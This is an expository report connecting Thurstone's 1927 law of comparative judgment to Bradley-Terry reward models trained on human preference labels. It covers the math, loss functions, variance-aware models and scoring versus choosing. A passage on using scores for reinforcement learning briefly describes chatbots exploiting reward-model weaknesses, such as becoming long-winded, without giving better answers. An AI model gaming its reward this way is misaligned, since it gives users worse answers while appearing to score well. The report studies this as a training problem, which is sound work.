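# Thurstone's law of comparative judgment and the choice of informative pairs in reward modelling from human preferences

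## From comparing weights to comparing chatbot answers

The law of comparative judgment is an equation that the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published in 1927. It converts people's judgments about which of two things is greater (heavier, more serious, better written) into positions on a latent scale, a line that nobody observes directly and that can only be inferred from those judgments. Reward modelling, a step in the training of chatbots, uses nearly the same idea. People choose between two answers to the same question, and a neural network learns from their choices to give any answer a single score. The usual formula for this step, the Bradley-Terry model, closely resembles the simplest form of Thurstone's law.

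### Measuring what people can compare but not score

Psychophysics studies how physical stimuli relate to the sensations they cause. In the 1840s, Ernst Weber had people compare pairs of weights and pairs of line segments. Gustav Fechner named the field and gave it its first mathematical theory in a book published in 1860. Many consider that book the start of scientific psychology (Dzhafarov and Colonius, *The Fechnerian Idea*, 2011).

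The method works with pairs because people have no natural unit for saying how heavy a small cylinder feels, but anyone can say which of two feels heavier. If the weights are close, the same person will answer differently on different tries, and the experimenter measures this inconsistency. The share of "heavier" replies is near half when the cylinders weigh the same and climbs towards 100% as the gap widens. A steeper climb means the person can detect smaller differences. The "just noticeable difference" is the gap at which the share reaches an agreed level, say three in four. Measuring this takes many trials. *The Psychophysics of Movement* sets the minimum at 100, and higher for an unpractised observer.

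Thurstone taught this material at the University of Chicago and found it dull. In *The Measurement of Social Attitudes*, an address of 1931, he said he had never seen a psychologist who much cared about any particular person's threshold for anything. So he kept the logic but asked students different questions, such as which of two nationalities they would rather associate with or which of two offences was more serious. With weights, the experimenter already knows the grams and wants to learn only how finely the observer discriminates. Seriousness has no physical unit, so both the positions of the offences and the fineness of the judgments have to be estimated from the same table of choices. The law needs no physical measurement, which Thurstone regarded in *The Measurement of Value* as perhaps its main characteristic.

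In 1927 Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, took nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and printed all 171 possible pairs. He had 266 students underline the worse offence in each pair, guessing if they had to. If 90% of them call A worse than B, but only 55% call B worse than C, then A and B must lie further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C. Thurstone used the full table of percentages to calculate a position for each offence, then checked how closely these positions reproduced the percentages. For seduction against forgery, the positions implied 83%, and the students' figure was 82%. Many pairs fitted more closely, some missed by 6 or 7 points, and an occasional one missed by 8 or 9.

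When students compared homicide with rape directly, 56% thought homicide was more serious. But rape ranked first on the scale, which was based on how each offence compared with all the others. Thurstone suggested that unreliable data might explain this disagreement. This is possible, because with 266 voters the standard error is about three percentage points, so 56% is only two standard errors from an even split.

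Thurstone tried a harder case the next year. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he asked 239 undergraduates, a group he had deliberately left mixed in religion and family origin, to state their preference in each of the 210 possible pairs of 21 national and ethnic groups. Twenty-one scale positions reproduced the 210 percentages with an average error of three points, which is a good fit for a subject so full of prejudice. Part of the misfit was ordinary inconsistency, since when he included some pairs twice in the questionnaire, the two results for the same pair differed by about two points on average.

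Thurstone then turned to opinions about pacifism, prohibition and the church. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), he granted that such opinions "scatter in many dimensions", but argued that people already assume a line when they readily call one man more pacifistic than another. Measuring a table's height does not imply that height is its only property. His scales started from 80 to 100 statements. Because 100 statements make 4,950 pairs, too many to compare in practice, he had readers sort the statements into eleven piles instead.

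All this work also departs from the law's ideal form, in which one observer judges each pair several hundred times. As a compromise, Thurstone had several hundred people judge each pair once, and treated the differences between people as if they were variation in one person's judgments. In the study of crimes he called this "a weak point in the argument".

### Making a reward model

A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, and then learns from worked examples to follow instructions. Neither stage teaches it much about which of two acceptable answers people would prefer. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people to judge answers rather than write them.

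Developers have one or more models produce two answers to a prompt, the text a user typed, and a rater picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, so it gives a network trained on it no information about whether the correct name or the polite warning led to the choice.

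The reward model is usually a language model itself. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. In training, the network processes the prompt with the first answer and outputs a score, then does the same with the second. An algorithm adjusts the network so that the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. After many thousands of labels, the network has learned which features of a text tend to occur in preferred answers, and it can score answers that no rater has seen.

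Developers then use those scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the chatbot's behaviour moves away from that of the model it started as. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a variant that trains the chatbot directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model.

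Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone after the first round of training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in its September 2026 version, places it beside training on worked examples and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Human preferences are now used largely for style and other qualities that people recognise but have trouble specifying. Judging these qualities is more like judging the seriousness of crimes than the weight of cylinders, because there is no independent measurement to check a reward model's score against.

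Developers use comparisons to rank whole chatbots as well. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. Its operators pool the votes from all prompts and give each model a single score.

### Few items many times, many items once

Thurstone's students and today's raters do broadly the same job, but the data they produce look very different. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) lists the sizes of many comparison datasets, including HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human choices between chatbot answers published by the AI company Anthropic, and a public release of Arena votes. The table below compares them with Thurstone's two experiments, with the last column calculated from the others.

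| Data | Items on the scale | Judgments | Judgments per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of crimes | 19 offences | about 45,500 | about 4,800 |
| Nationality preferences | 21 groups | about 50,200 | about 4,800 |
| Chatbot Arena release | 53 models | 136,000 | about 5,100 |
| HH-RLHF | 320,000 answers | 160,000 | 1 |

Arena resembles Thurstone's setting because it has few items and each is compared with many others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites the larger count of more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, which is over 26,000 for each model. In HH-RLHF, each answer appears in only one comparison, judged by one rater. The paper describes this as the typical situation in reward modelling.

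Thurstone could convert the percentage of students who thought forgery worse than bootlegging, 75.4%, into a distance on a scale. But when a pair of chatbot answers has only one label, the percentage is either 0% or 100%, and the law would put the two answers infinitely far apart. In the nationality study, Thurstone dropped every percentage above 97 or below 3 as too unreliable, a rule that would exclude all of HH-RLHF. His method of testing a scale can't be used either, because there are no observed percentages for the scores to reproduce.

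The number of comparisons needed leads to the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues note that estimating separate scores for N items from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A preference dataset typically has N/2. For 320,000 answers, ignoring constant factors, about four million comparisons would be needed, but only 160,000 labels exist. Worse, answers to different prompts are never compared, so the data split into thousands of separate groups whose scores cannot be placed on a common scale.

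Reward models avoid this problem because one network scores every answer from its text, so a label on one pair shifts the scores of all the answers that the network treats as similar. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* accordingly treats the islands as no problem when a single scoring function covers them all. That seems right, but the scores then depend on the network's ability to carry over what it learned from other texts. Each answer is judged at most once, whereas Thurstone had thousands of judgments of each offence.

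Every student judged the same offences, such as homicide and vagrancy, but chatbot answers change as the model is trained. Developers prefer labels on answers from a recent version of the model, because writing style varies between models, so they collect fresh answers as training proceeds. Lambert calls the need for such data "not well documented", though published accounts of several well-known models are consistent with it. The labels are also expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data company at about $500,000, and expects buyers to discard a good part of the early batches.

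The scores are also used differently, and a scale that is accurate enough to describe people's choices may not be accurate enough to optimise. Thurstone's work was finished once he had placed his offences on a line, and an error of a few points in one of them harmed no one. Reinforcement learning, however, searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, and some of those will be answers it overrates. Liu and colleagues warn that the chatbot may exploit such weaknesses without giving better answers, which is the reason for the penalty on drifting. If raters mildly prefer long answers, for instance, a survey of their opinions would be slightly off, but a chatbot that trains against their scores may become long-winded.

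One question throughout this report is whether a single latent scale fits raters' choices when some of those choices are intransitive, meaning that people prefer A to B, B to C, and yet C to A. No ordering of the three answers along a scale matches all three preferences. A dataset with only two answers per prompt cannot contain such a cycle, so the evidence has to come from datasets that compare three or more answers to the same prompt.

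The other question is whether active pair selection produces a better reward model than the same number of labels on pairs drawn at random. Active pair selection means choosing the next pair by how much the model is expected to learn from its label. Labelling takes money and effort. Thurstone collected judgments on every pair of nineteen offences, but stopped using paired comparison when he had a hundred statements. Nobody can label every pair of answers that a chatbot might produce, so somebody has to decide which pairs the raters see.

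## Thurstone's law and the loss function of a reward model

Thurstone's law starts from the observation that the same thing strikes a person slightly differently each time. A page of handwriting may look fine one day and only decent the next. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone called such an impression a "discriminal process" and let readers think of it as "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical". His argument requires only that impressions vary in strength and that a person comparing two items picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment.

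### From two impressions to a percentage

Over many occasions, the impressions of an item follow a normal distribution around a typical value, which is the item's position on the latent scale. Items A and B have positions S₁ and S₂, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Thurstone called the scatter of an item's impressions its "discriminal dispersion", which is large for an ambiguous item.

The person chooses A whenever A's impression minus B's is positive. This difference follows a bell curve too, centred on S₁ − S₂, with standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂), where ρ is the correlation between the two impressions within a single judgment. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, which makes ρ positive, and the shared error cancels out of the difference. A good specimen can also make the other look worse by contrast, which makes ρ negative and the difference more variable.

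The chance of choosing A is the share of the difference's bell curve that lies above zero:

P(A over B) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) )

Here Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. Thurstone wrote the law the other way round, because he had the percentages and wanted the positions:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The new symbol, x₁₂, is the observed percentage converted back into standard deviations: 0 for an even split, 0.50 for 69%, 1 for 84%.

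Nobody can observe an impression, and Thurstone did not claim to know that a single observer's impressions follow a bell curve. He defined the scale as whatever spacing of the items makes the impressions follow one. The definition can still fail, because a spacing that gives one item a bell curve must also give its neighbours one. Thurstone suggested trying rectangular and triangular distributions on the same data, and expected only one shape to prove consistent. He was too hopeful, since the Bradley-Terry model uses another shape and usually fits about as well.

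### Five cases, from general to simple

The full equation cannot be solved as it stands. If every pair has its own correlation, each new percentage adds a new unknown. Thurstone therefore set out five cases, most of which simplify the equation by making a further assumption.

| Case | Who judges | Correlation | Dispersions | Fewest items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | one person, each pair many times | the same for every pair | free to differ | 5 |
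| II | many people, each pair once | the same for every pair | free to differ | 5 |
| III | either | zero | free to differ | 4 |
| IV | either | zero | nearly equal | 4 |
| V | either | zero | all equal | 2 |

The last column comes from counting percentages and unknowns. Five items make ten pairs, which give ten percentages. The nine unknowns in Case I are four positions, four dispersions and one correlation. The fifth item's position and dispersion are not unknowns because they set the zero point and the unit. With ten percentages and nine unknowns, the equations have a solution. Four items would give only six percentages for seven unknowns.

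Case II, which covers both Thurstone's own surveys and preference labels, uses the same equation, but the bell curve becomes an assumption about the group instead of a definition. Thurstone thought this assumption was safe unless prejudices split the group "in some curious way".

Thurstone defended the zero correlation of Case III for complicated things such as handwriting, where he expected contrast between neighbours to be slight. Case IV lets the dispersions differ by a modest fraction, ideally no more than half. The square root is then close to 0.707(σ₁ + σ₂), which turns the law into a linear equation that a person could handle with pencil and paper. Case V sets all dispersions equal and uses that common value as the unit, which leaves

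S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 x₁₂

where 1.41 is the square root of 2. Case V is actually a little more tolerant than Thurstone's list of assumptions suggests. If all pairs share some correlation other than zero, every gap shrinks or grows by the same factor, and the relative spacing of the items survives.

Thurstone thought Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling", expected Case IV to be the most useful, and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. Statisticians nonetheless usually mean Case V by "the Thurstone model".

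Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* illustrates the warning with an invented example. Judges prefer specimen B to specimen A 71% of the time, and C to B equally often, so Case V would space the three evenly. But Thurstone made each specimen 1.5 times as ambiguous as the one before, which under the law makes the gap from B to C 1.5 times the gap from A to B. The predictions for the remaining pair are still close. Judges would prefer C to A about 84.5% of the time on Thurstone's figures and 86.6% under Case V. So a scale can reproduce people's choices to within two or three percentage points and still have its distances badly wrong.

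### Two percentages predict a third

Suppose people choose A over B 69% of the time, and B over C 69% of the time. Each percentage converts to a gap of 0.50, measured in standard deviations of the difference. The gaps add on a single line, so A is 1.00 above C. Case V therefore predicts that people will choose A over C Φ(1.00) = 84% of the time.

Case V can fail only when there are at least three items, because two gaps must then match three percentages. If people in fact choose A over C 70% of the time, no placement of the three items on a line will fit all three percentages.

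The prediction depends heavily on the assumption of equal dispersions. If B has twice the dispersion of A and C, the same two figures of 69% imply that people choose A over C 94% of the time. If A and C each have twice the dispersion of B, the figure is 79%. An experimenter who observes 79% could attribute it to unequal dispersions or drop the assumption that the options lie on a single scale, and the three percentages alone are not enough to decide between these explanations.

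The zero point and unit of the resulting scale are arbitrary. Positions of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 predict the same choices as 101.0, 100.5 and 100, so a position of zero does not mean "worthless", and an item at 2 is not twice as good as an item at 1. Thurstone used the dispersion of a single item as the unit, which makes each gap in the example 0.71. The educational psychologist Edward Thorndike had earlier used the standard deviation of the difference, which makes each gap 0.50.

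### The logistic twin

The bell curve enters the derivation only through the scatter of the impressions. Suppose that impressions scatter instead according to a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random values. The larger impression still wins. The difference between two independent Gumbel values of equal spread follows a logistic distribution, and the chance of choosing A becomes

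P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty derivations, many of which involve no impressions. One starts from odds. If the odds of A over B are 2 to 1 and those of B over C are 3 to 1, it seems natural that the odds of A over C should be 6 to 1. I. J. Good showed in 1955 that requiring this rule for every three items implies the Bradley-Terry model. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the gap between two items on the scale is the log-odds of the choice between them.

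In the three-item example, 69% corresponds to odds of about 2.2 to 1. Squaring these odds gives about 5 to 1, or 83%, compared with the 84% predicted by Case V. An experimenter would need about ten thousand judgments of A against C to separate the two predictions by two standard errors, and would also have to know the other two percentages exactly.

The curves are this close everywhere near the middle. With its horizontal axis rescaled by a factor of about 1.7, the logistic curve stays within one percentage point of the normal curve. The two differ substantially in relative terms only for very lopsided pairs. In a chain of seven items, each chosen over the next 69% of the time, the last item would be chosen over the first about once in 700 comparisons under Case V and about once in 120 under Bradley-Terry. But lopsided percentages are also the hardest to measure, and Thurstone discarded them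 in the nationality study.

Hamilton and colleagues report that fitted Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are usually very similar. Hamilton also recalls being asked at a conference why anyone would choose Bradley-Terry over Thurstone, and giving a vague answer about simplicity. Sun, Shen and Ton point to work on chess ratings that favours Bradley-Terry's logistic curve because it fits better as well as being convenient. A typical preference dataset has two answers to each prompt. If each answer's score is fitted freely, even unlimited labels could not show which curve is right, because either curve can match any preference percentage for an isolated pair by adjusting the gap between the two scores.

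### Turning the law into a loss

Both models fit a separate number for each item. A reward model replaces that number with r(x, y), the output of a network given prompt x and answer y. The rest of the formula is unchanged, so the probability that a rater chooses answer y₁ over answer y₂ is the logistic function of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reward-model training as fitting a random utility model, the general term for a model in which hidden, noisy values determine choices.

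Training searches for the network settings that make the observed labels most probable. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each label then contributes

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(−gap))

where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is ahead by 1.6, as A is ahead of C in the logistic version of the example, the loss is 0.18. If it is behind by 1.6, the loss is 1.78.

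The less probable a label is under the model, the more strongly it pushes the gap between the two scores up or down. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the gap equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. At a gap of 1.6, the slope's size is 0.17 for a label that agrees with the model and 0.83 for one that contradicts it, and the two labels push the gap in opposite directions. If 69 of 100 raters choose A from the same pair, these pushes balance when the model gives A a probability of 69%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.80. Thurstone would have used a table to convert the same percentage into a distance.

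This balance depends on the logarithm. Lambert notes that maximising the average probability of the labels differs from maximising their average log-probability. On those 100 raters, the average probability is highest when the model gives A a probability of 100%, so the minority's preference would not affect the scores.

When a pair has only one label, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite, like the infinite distance in Thurstone's formula. Reward models avoid this because the same network parameters must also fit many other pairs, some of which reduce the gap, and because developers stop training early. Lambert describes a single pass through the data as the most common practice, to avoid overfitting.

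All this assumes that some set of scores reproduces the choice probabilities. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that when none does, minimizing the loss produces the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. The selection of pairs therefore affects only how precisely training recovers the latent scale if a single scale fits and the network can represent it, but if no single scale fits, the selection changes which scores training approaches, even with unlimited labels.

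Pukdee and colleagues also show that a dataset can satisfy the Bradley-Terry model by construction. This happens when, for each prompt, the winning answers come from one source and the losing answers come independently from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers. A developer can produce such data by pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's and labelling the strong ones as preferred. The model will fit these data very well, but the fit does not show whether human preferences lie on a single scale.

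### What the network adds

A label on one prompt can shift the scores of answers to another through the last layer of the reward model, which multiplies each of several thousand features of the text by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature responds to answers that cite a source. If a rater prefers the sourced answer to a question about South African politics, training raises the weight on that feature, and the scores of sourced answers about tax law and gardening rise too. If the features are fixed, training reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features, which statisticians were already applying to Bradley-Terry models in the 1970s. In a real reward model, training also adjusts the features.

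Sun, Shen and Ton prove that a network trained in this way on fixed features recovers the true differences in reward as labels accumulate. Their proof assumes that a true reward exists, that it varies smoothly, and that the features contain everything it depends on. If raters care about accuracy but no feature reflects it, more labels will not fix the resulting error.

Features that depend only on the prompt, such as its topic or difficulty, are the same for two answers to that prompt. They cancel when the loss subtracts one score from the other, so the labels provide no information about their weights. A developer could add 5 to the score of every answer to a cooking prompt without changing the probability of any label. A recipe that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than legal advice that scores 2. Sun, Shen and Ton suggest asking raters to compare answers to different prompts,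 which would determine these offsets but give the raters a stranger task.

### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model may not need the distances, which are so hard to establish. To pick the best of several candidate answers, developers only need to know which one scores highest. Any model that puts answers in the same order as the true reward, a property they call order consistency, will pick the same answer, even if the distances between its scores are different.

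The argument does not depend on the logistic curve. It assumes only that raters are more often right when the true gap in quality between two answers is wider, which holds in both Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry. The paper then proposes a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict, from one answer at a time, whether that answer won its comparison, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the score. More than 12,000 experimental runs, with six language models and two datasets, support the classifier as a workable alternative.

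They also prove that a model which nearly always agrees with the raters' labels will nearly always agree with the true order. But this guarantee requires, at a minimum, that raters order each pair correctly more than 90% of the time, on all but a small share of pairs. Raters fall far short of that on a pair like A and B in the example, where people split 69 to 31.

Distances are harder to learn than order. Mistaking a preference probability of 50% for 51% changes the log-odds by 0.04, while mistaking 98% for 99% changes them by 0.70, more than seventeen times as much. For lopsided pairs, a model can therefore predict the order with near certainty but estimate the gap very poorly.

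Sun, Shen and Ton make their claim for settings such as sampling-based optimization, where a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the top score. Reinforcement learning instead averages scores over many prompts. Suppose training could push a chatbot towards either of two habits. The first earns 1 on each of two prompts. The second earns 3 on one prompt and 0 on the other, so it has the higher average, 1.5 against 1. Taking the square root of every score keeps the answers in the same order but lowers the second habit's average to 0.87, so the first habit now has the higher average. A system that picks the best answer to each prompt would make the same choices with either set of scores.

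The penalty on drifting away from the original model makes the size of score gaps matter, even between answers to the same prompt. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write the usual objective as the average score minus a constant β times a measure of how far the chatbot has drifted. The chatbot that maximises this objective gives each answer its original probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β set to 1, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. Two reward models that agree on every ranking can thus produce noticeably different chatbots. Offsets between prompts are harmless here, because adding 5 to the score of every answer to a cooking question raises the average by the same amount whatever the chatbot does.

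In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that fits this reasoning. They trained several reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair, and used each model both to pick the best of several answers and to supply the scores for reinforcement learning. A larger reward model, standing in for human judgment, then rated the results. Three of the reward models did about equally well at picking: a Bradley-Terry model trained on the share of raters who chose each answer, a Bradley-Terry model trained on the majority vote, and a model with a separate spread for each answer. In reinforcement learning, the results from the second and third quickly deteriorated. Wrong distances between scores are one possible reason. But reinforcement learning also drives a chatbot towards answers unlike any in the training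 data, and a reward model may put those in the wrong order too. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### Scores with a spread

The Bradley-Terry model, like Thurstone's Case V, assumes the same amount of noise for every answer. If raters split 60 to 40 over two answers, the model can only represent this as a small gap of 0.41 in log-odds. But the split could mean either that the raters found the answers nearly equal or that one answer is much better on average but divisive. Thurstone's Case III can distinguish these possibilities because it gives each item its own dispersion. Several recent reward models also include a separate dispersion for each answer.

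The most direct version outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer and puts them into Thurstone's formula with zero correlation. Fang and colleagues point out that doubling all the means and all the standard deviations leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Thurstone's scale had the same arbitrary unit, which he set to one specimen's dispersion, and a developer could do something similar. A shortage of comparisons is harder to overcome, because Case III needs at least four items, all compared with one another, and preference datasets rarely provide this. Whatever the model learns about spread therefore has to come from features that it shares across prompts.

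The plain two-number model gained little over Bradley-Terry. Fang and colleagues trained models on four datasets that record disagreement and tested how often the models picked the better answer in RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs. With a mid-sized network trained on MultiPref, the two-number model was right 73.2% of the time and Bradley-Terry 71.7%. After training on another dataset, HelpSteer3, the figures were 78.7% and 79.4%. The learned means and spreads were strongly correlated, so the spread added little to the mean.

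Their remedy is to add two coarse labels for each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. The rates at which an answer clears the two bars determine its mean and standard deviation. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. An answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time must have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the rates are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. With these labels, the best RewardBench results rose to 82.1% for MultiPref and 83.8% for HelpSteer3.

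Some of that gain may have come from what the new model learned from other models, since existing reward models and language models acting as judges supplied the anchor labels. But on a second benchmark, PPE-P, plain Bradley-Terry trained on MultiPref scored 59.3%, ahead of one of the anchored versions at 58.2%. Fang and colleagues also used the spread to choose answers. When they ranked candidates by a pessimistic estimate, the mean minus some multiple of the spread, the selected answers were better on average.

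The spread in a reward model can reflect variation in judgment, which Thurstone's dispersion describes and which remains however much data one collects. It can also reflect a lack of similar texts in the training data, which more labels would remedy. Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested their model for both. As they reversed a growing share of the training labels, the reported uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell as the labels favoured the wrong answers more consistently. Uncertainty was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. Their model gives each answer a normal distribution and then applies the logistic curve, so a choice contains noise from two sources. They measure uncertainty by how much an answer's distribution overlaps with those of other answers, and subtract a multiple of it from the score during reinforcement learning.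 A chatbot trained against a standard Bradley-Terry model peaked at around step 600 and then got worse. With the uncertainty penalty, it improved for longer and reached a higher peak.

A bell curve has only one peak, so if half the raters love an answer and the other half hate it, the curve puts the typical impression in the middle, where no rater's opinion lies. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead has the reward model assign a probability to each of a fixed set of ratings, so an answer can have one peak at the top and another at the bottom. The probability that one answer is chosen is still the chance that a rating drawn for it exceeds a rating drawn for the other. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) goes further and has a network learn a distribution of any shape.

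The 32-billion-parameter version of the ratings model averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, and a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model averaged 68.6%. The two were built on different language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra humps.

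## What a rater can report: scores, choices, ties, strength and time

Thurstone asked people which of two crimes was more serious because people have no natural unit for seriousness. Developers of reward models ask for choices on the same premise, that people compare better than they rate. Experiments on perception mostly support this premise, but the evidence from chatbot answers is more mixed. A bare choice leaves out things a rater could have reported, such as a tie or a strong preference.

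### Naming a tone and telling two apart

In an absolute identification experiment, a listener hears one tone at a time and names it by a number learnt beforehand. When the tones differ only in pitch, listeners never confuse them if there are two or three, and rarely if there are four. With five or more they often do, even with unlimited time to reply, and with fourteen they make many mistakes. The same people do much better when they only have to tell two of the tones apart.

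In 2005 Stewart, Brown and Chater proposed, in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, that listeners can number tones by pitch without a stored scale of pitch. In their model, a listener judges how far the current tone is from the previous one and combines that difference with the previous tone's correct number, which the experimenter has supplied. If the last tone was a 4 and this one sounds slightly higher, the listener replies 5. If raters work in the same way, a score is partly a comparison with the previous answer they read. An answer that earns 3 out of 5 after an excellent one might have earned 4 after a poor one.

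Psychologists dispute this account. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, granted that the model predicts nearly all the classic patterns in people's replies, but objected that it doesn't predict how long they take to reply. They also found that listeners were more accurate after a large jump in pitch, which the model could match only by getting other effects wrong. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, answered that the model does predict this improvement when fitted to the raw data, but underestimates its size. Later experiments in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* again counted against the model.

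The premise behind preference labels holds either way, since nobody disputes that people can tell apart more levels than they can identify. But tones differ in only one respect and a listener must rely on memory, while someone rating a chatbot's answer can have a written description of what a 3 and a 4 mean.

### When comparing beats scoring

Two scores can be converted into a choice, but not the reverse. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that this makes scores more informative than choices only if both kinds of judgment are equally noisy. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers. Some randomly selected workers entered a number for each item, and the others chose the larger of two. The researchers then converted the scores into choices and counted the errors. The table shows the figures from a later paper, *Estimation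 from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015).

| Task | Errors, choosing | Errors, scoring | Time, choosing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
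| Advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Choosing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, though often not by much. The 2014 version had reported a far larger gap for distances, 17% against 46%. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so their figures count disagreements between workers. The exception was taglines, which workers judged for originality, clarity and relevance, and which are probably the task most like judging a chatbot's answers. Choosing also saved less time than it appears to have done, because it put the questions in pairs and so presumably asked for about half as many replies, which would make the time per reply roughly the same.

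A choice is still only one of two outcomes, whereas a score can take many values, so lower noise does not settle the matter. Suppose workers make n judgments of d items, spread evenly. If each score has noise with standard deviation σ_c, the average squared error in an item's estimated position is

error from scoring = σ_c² d/n

If choices follow Thurstone's Case V, the error is σ² d/n times a constant, where σ is the noise in the perceived difference. The constant depends on how widely the items are spread relative to the noise. The number of items, d, and the number of judgments, n, affect both methods equally, so the decision between them depends only on the two noise levels and the spread.

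Shah and colleagues could give only very loose bounds on the constant. On the 2014 figures, choosing is certain to do better than scoring only if σ_c is at least nine times σ, and scoring is certain to do better only if σ_c is less than about a seventieth of σ. For items that lie close together, a standard large-sample calculation shows more precisely that choosing does better if σ is below about 1.13σ_c. A worker who privately scored both items and subtracted would have σ = 1.41σ_c, so reporting the scores would be better. For choosing to do better, looking at the items side by side has to remove at least a fifth of that noise. In Thurstone's equation, this happens when the correlation between the two impressions exceeds about 0.36.

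The researchers also estimated positions from five workers at a time on three of the tasks. Choices gave about half the squared error of scores for distances between cities (0.168 against 0.330) and slightly less error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of judgment were almost equally noisy, scores did as well as choices (0.350 against 0.358). Choices gave the better ranking in all three tasks, so scores for spelling matched them only in estimating how far apart the items were.

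When it is unclear which method to use, Shah and colleagues advise trying both on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. This is hard for qualities such as style, which have no known answers.

### Scores and choices for the same chatbot answers

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both scores and choices for the same prompts and answers. Three to five raters saw each pair of answers. They scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which answer was slightly better, better or much better. Starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, the researchers trained a regression reward model to predict an answer's helpfulness score and Bradley-Terry reward models to learn from the choices.

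On RewardBench, the regression model was right on 93.0% of pairs and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model on 91.5%. The regression model did better on safety (94.6% against 90.5%) and on hard chat questions, while Bradley-Terry did better on reasoning (97.9% against 95.8%). Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better") raised the Bradley-Terry model to 92.7%, nearly closing the gap. Requiring a wider score gap for stronger preferences instead left it at 91.5%. Using both kinds of data gave the best results. A Bradley-Terry model that started from the trained regression model and weighted pairs by strength reached 93.7%, and a further adjustment to its parameters raised this to 94.1%.

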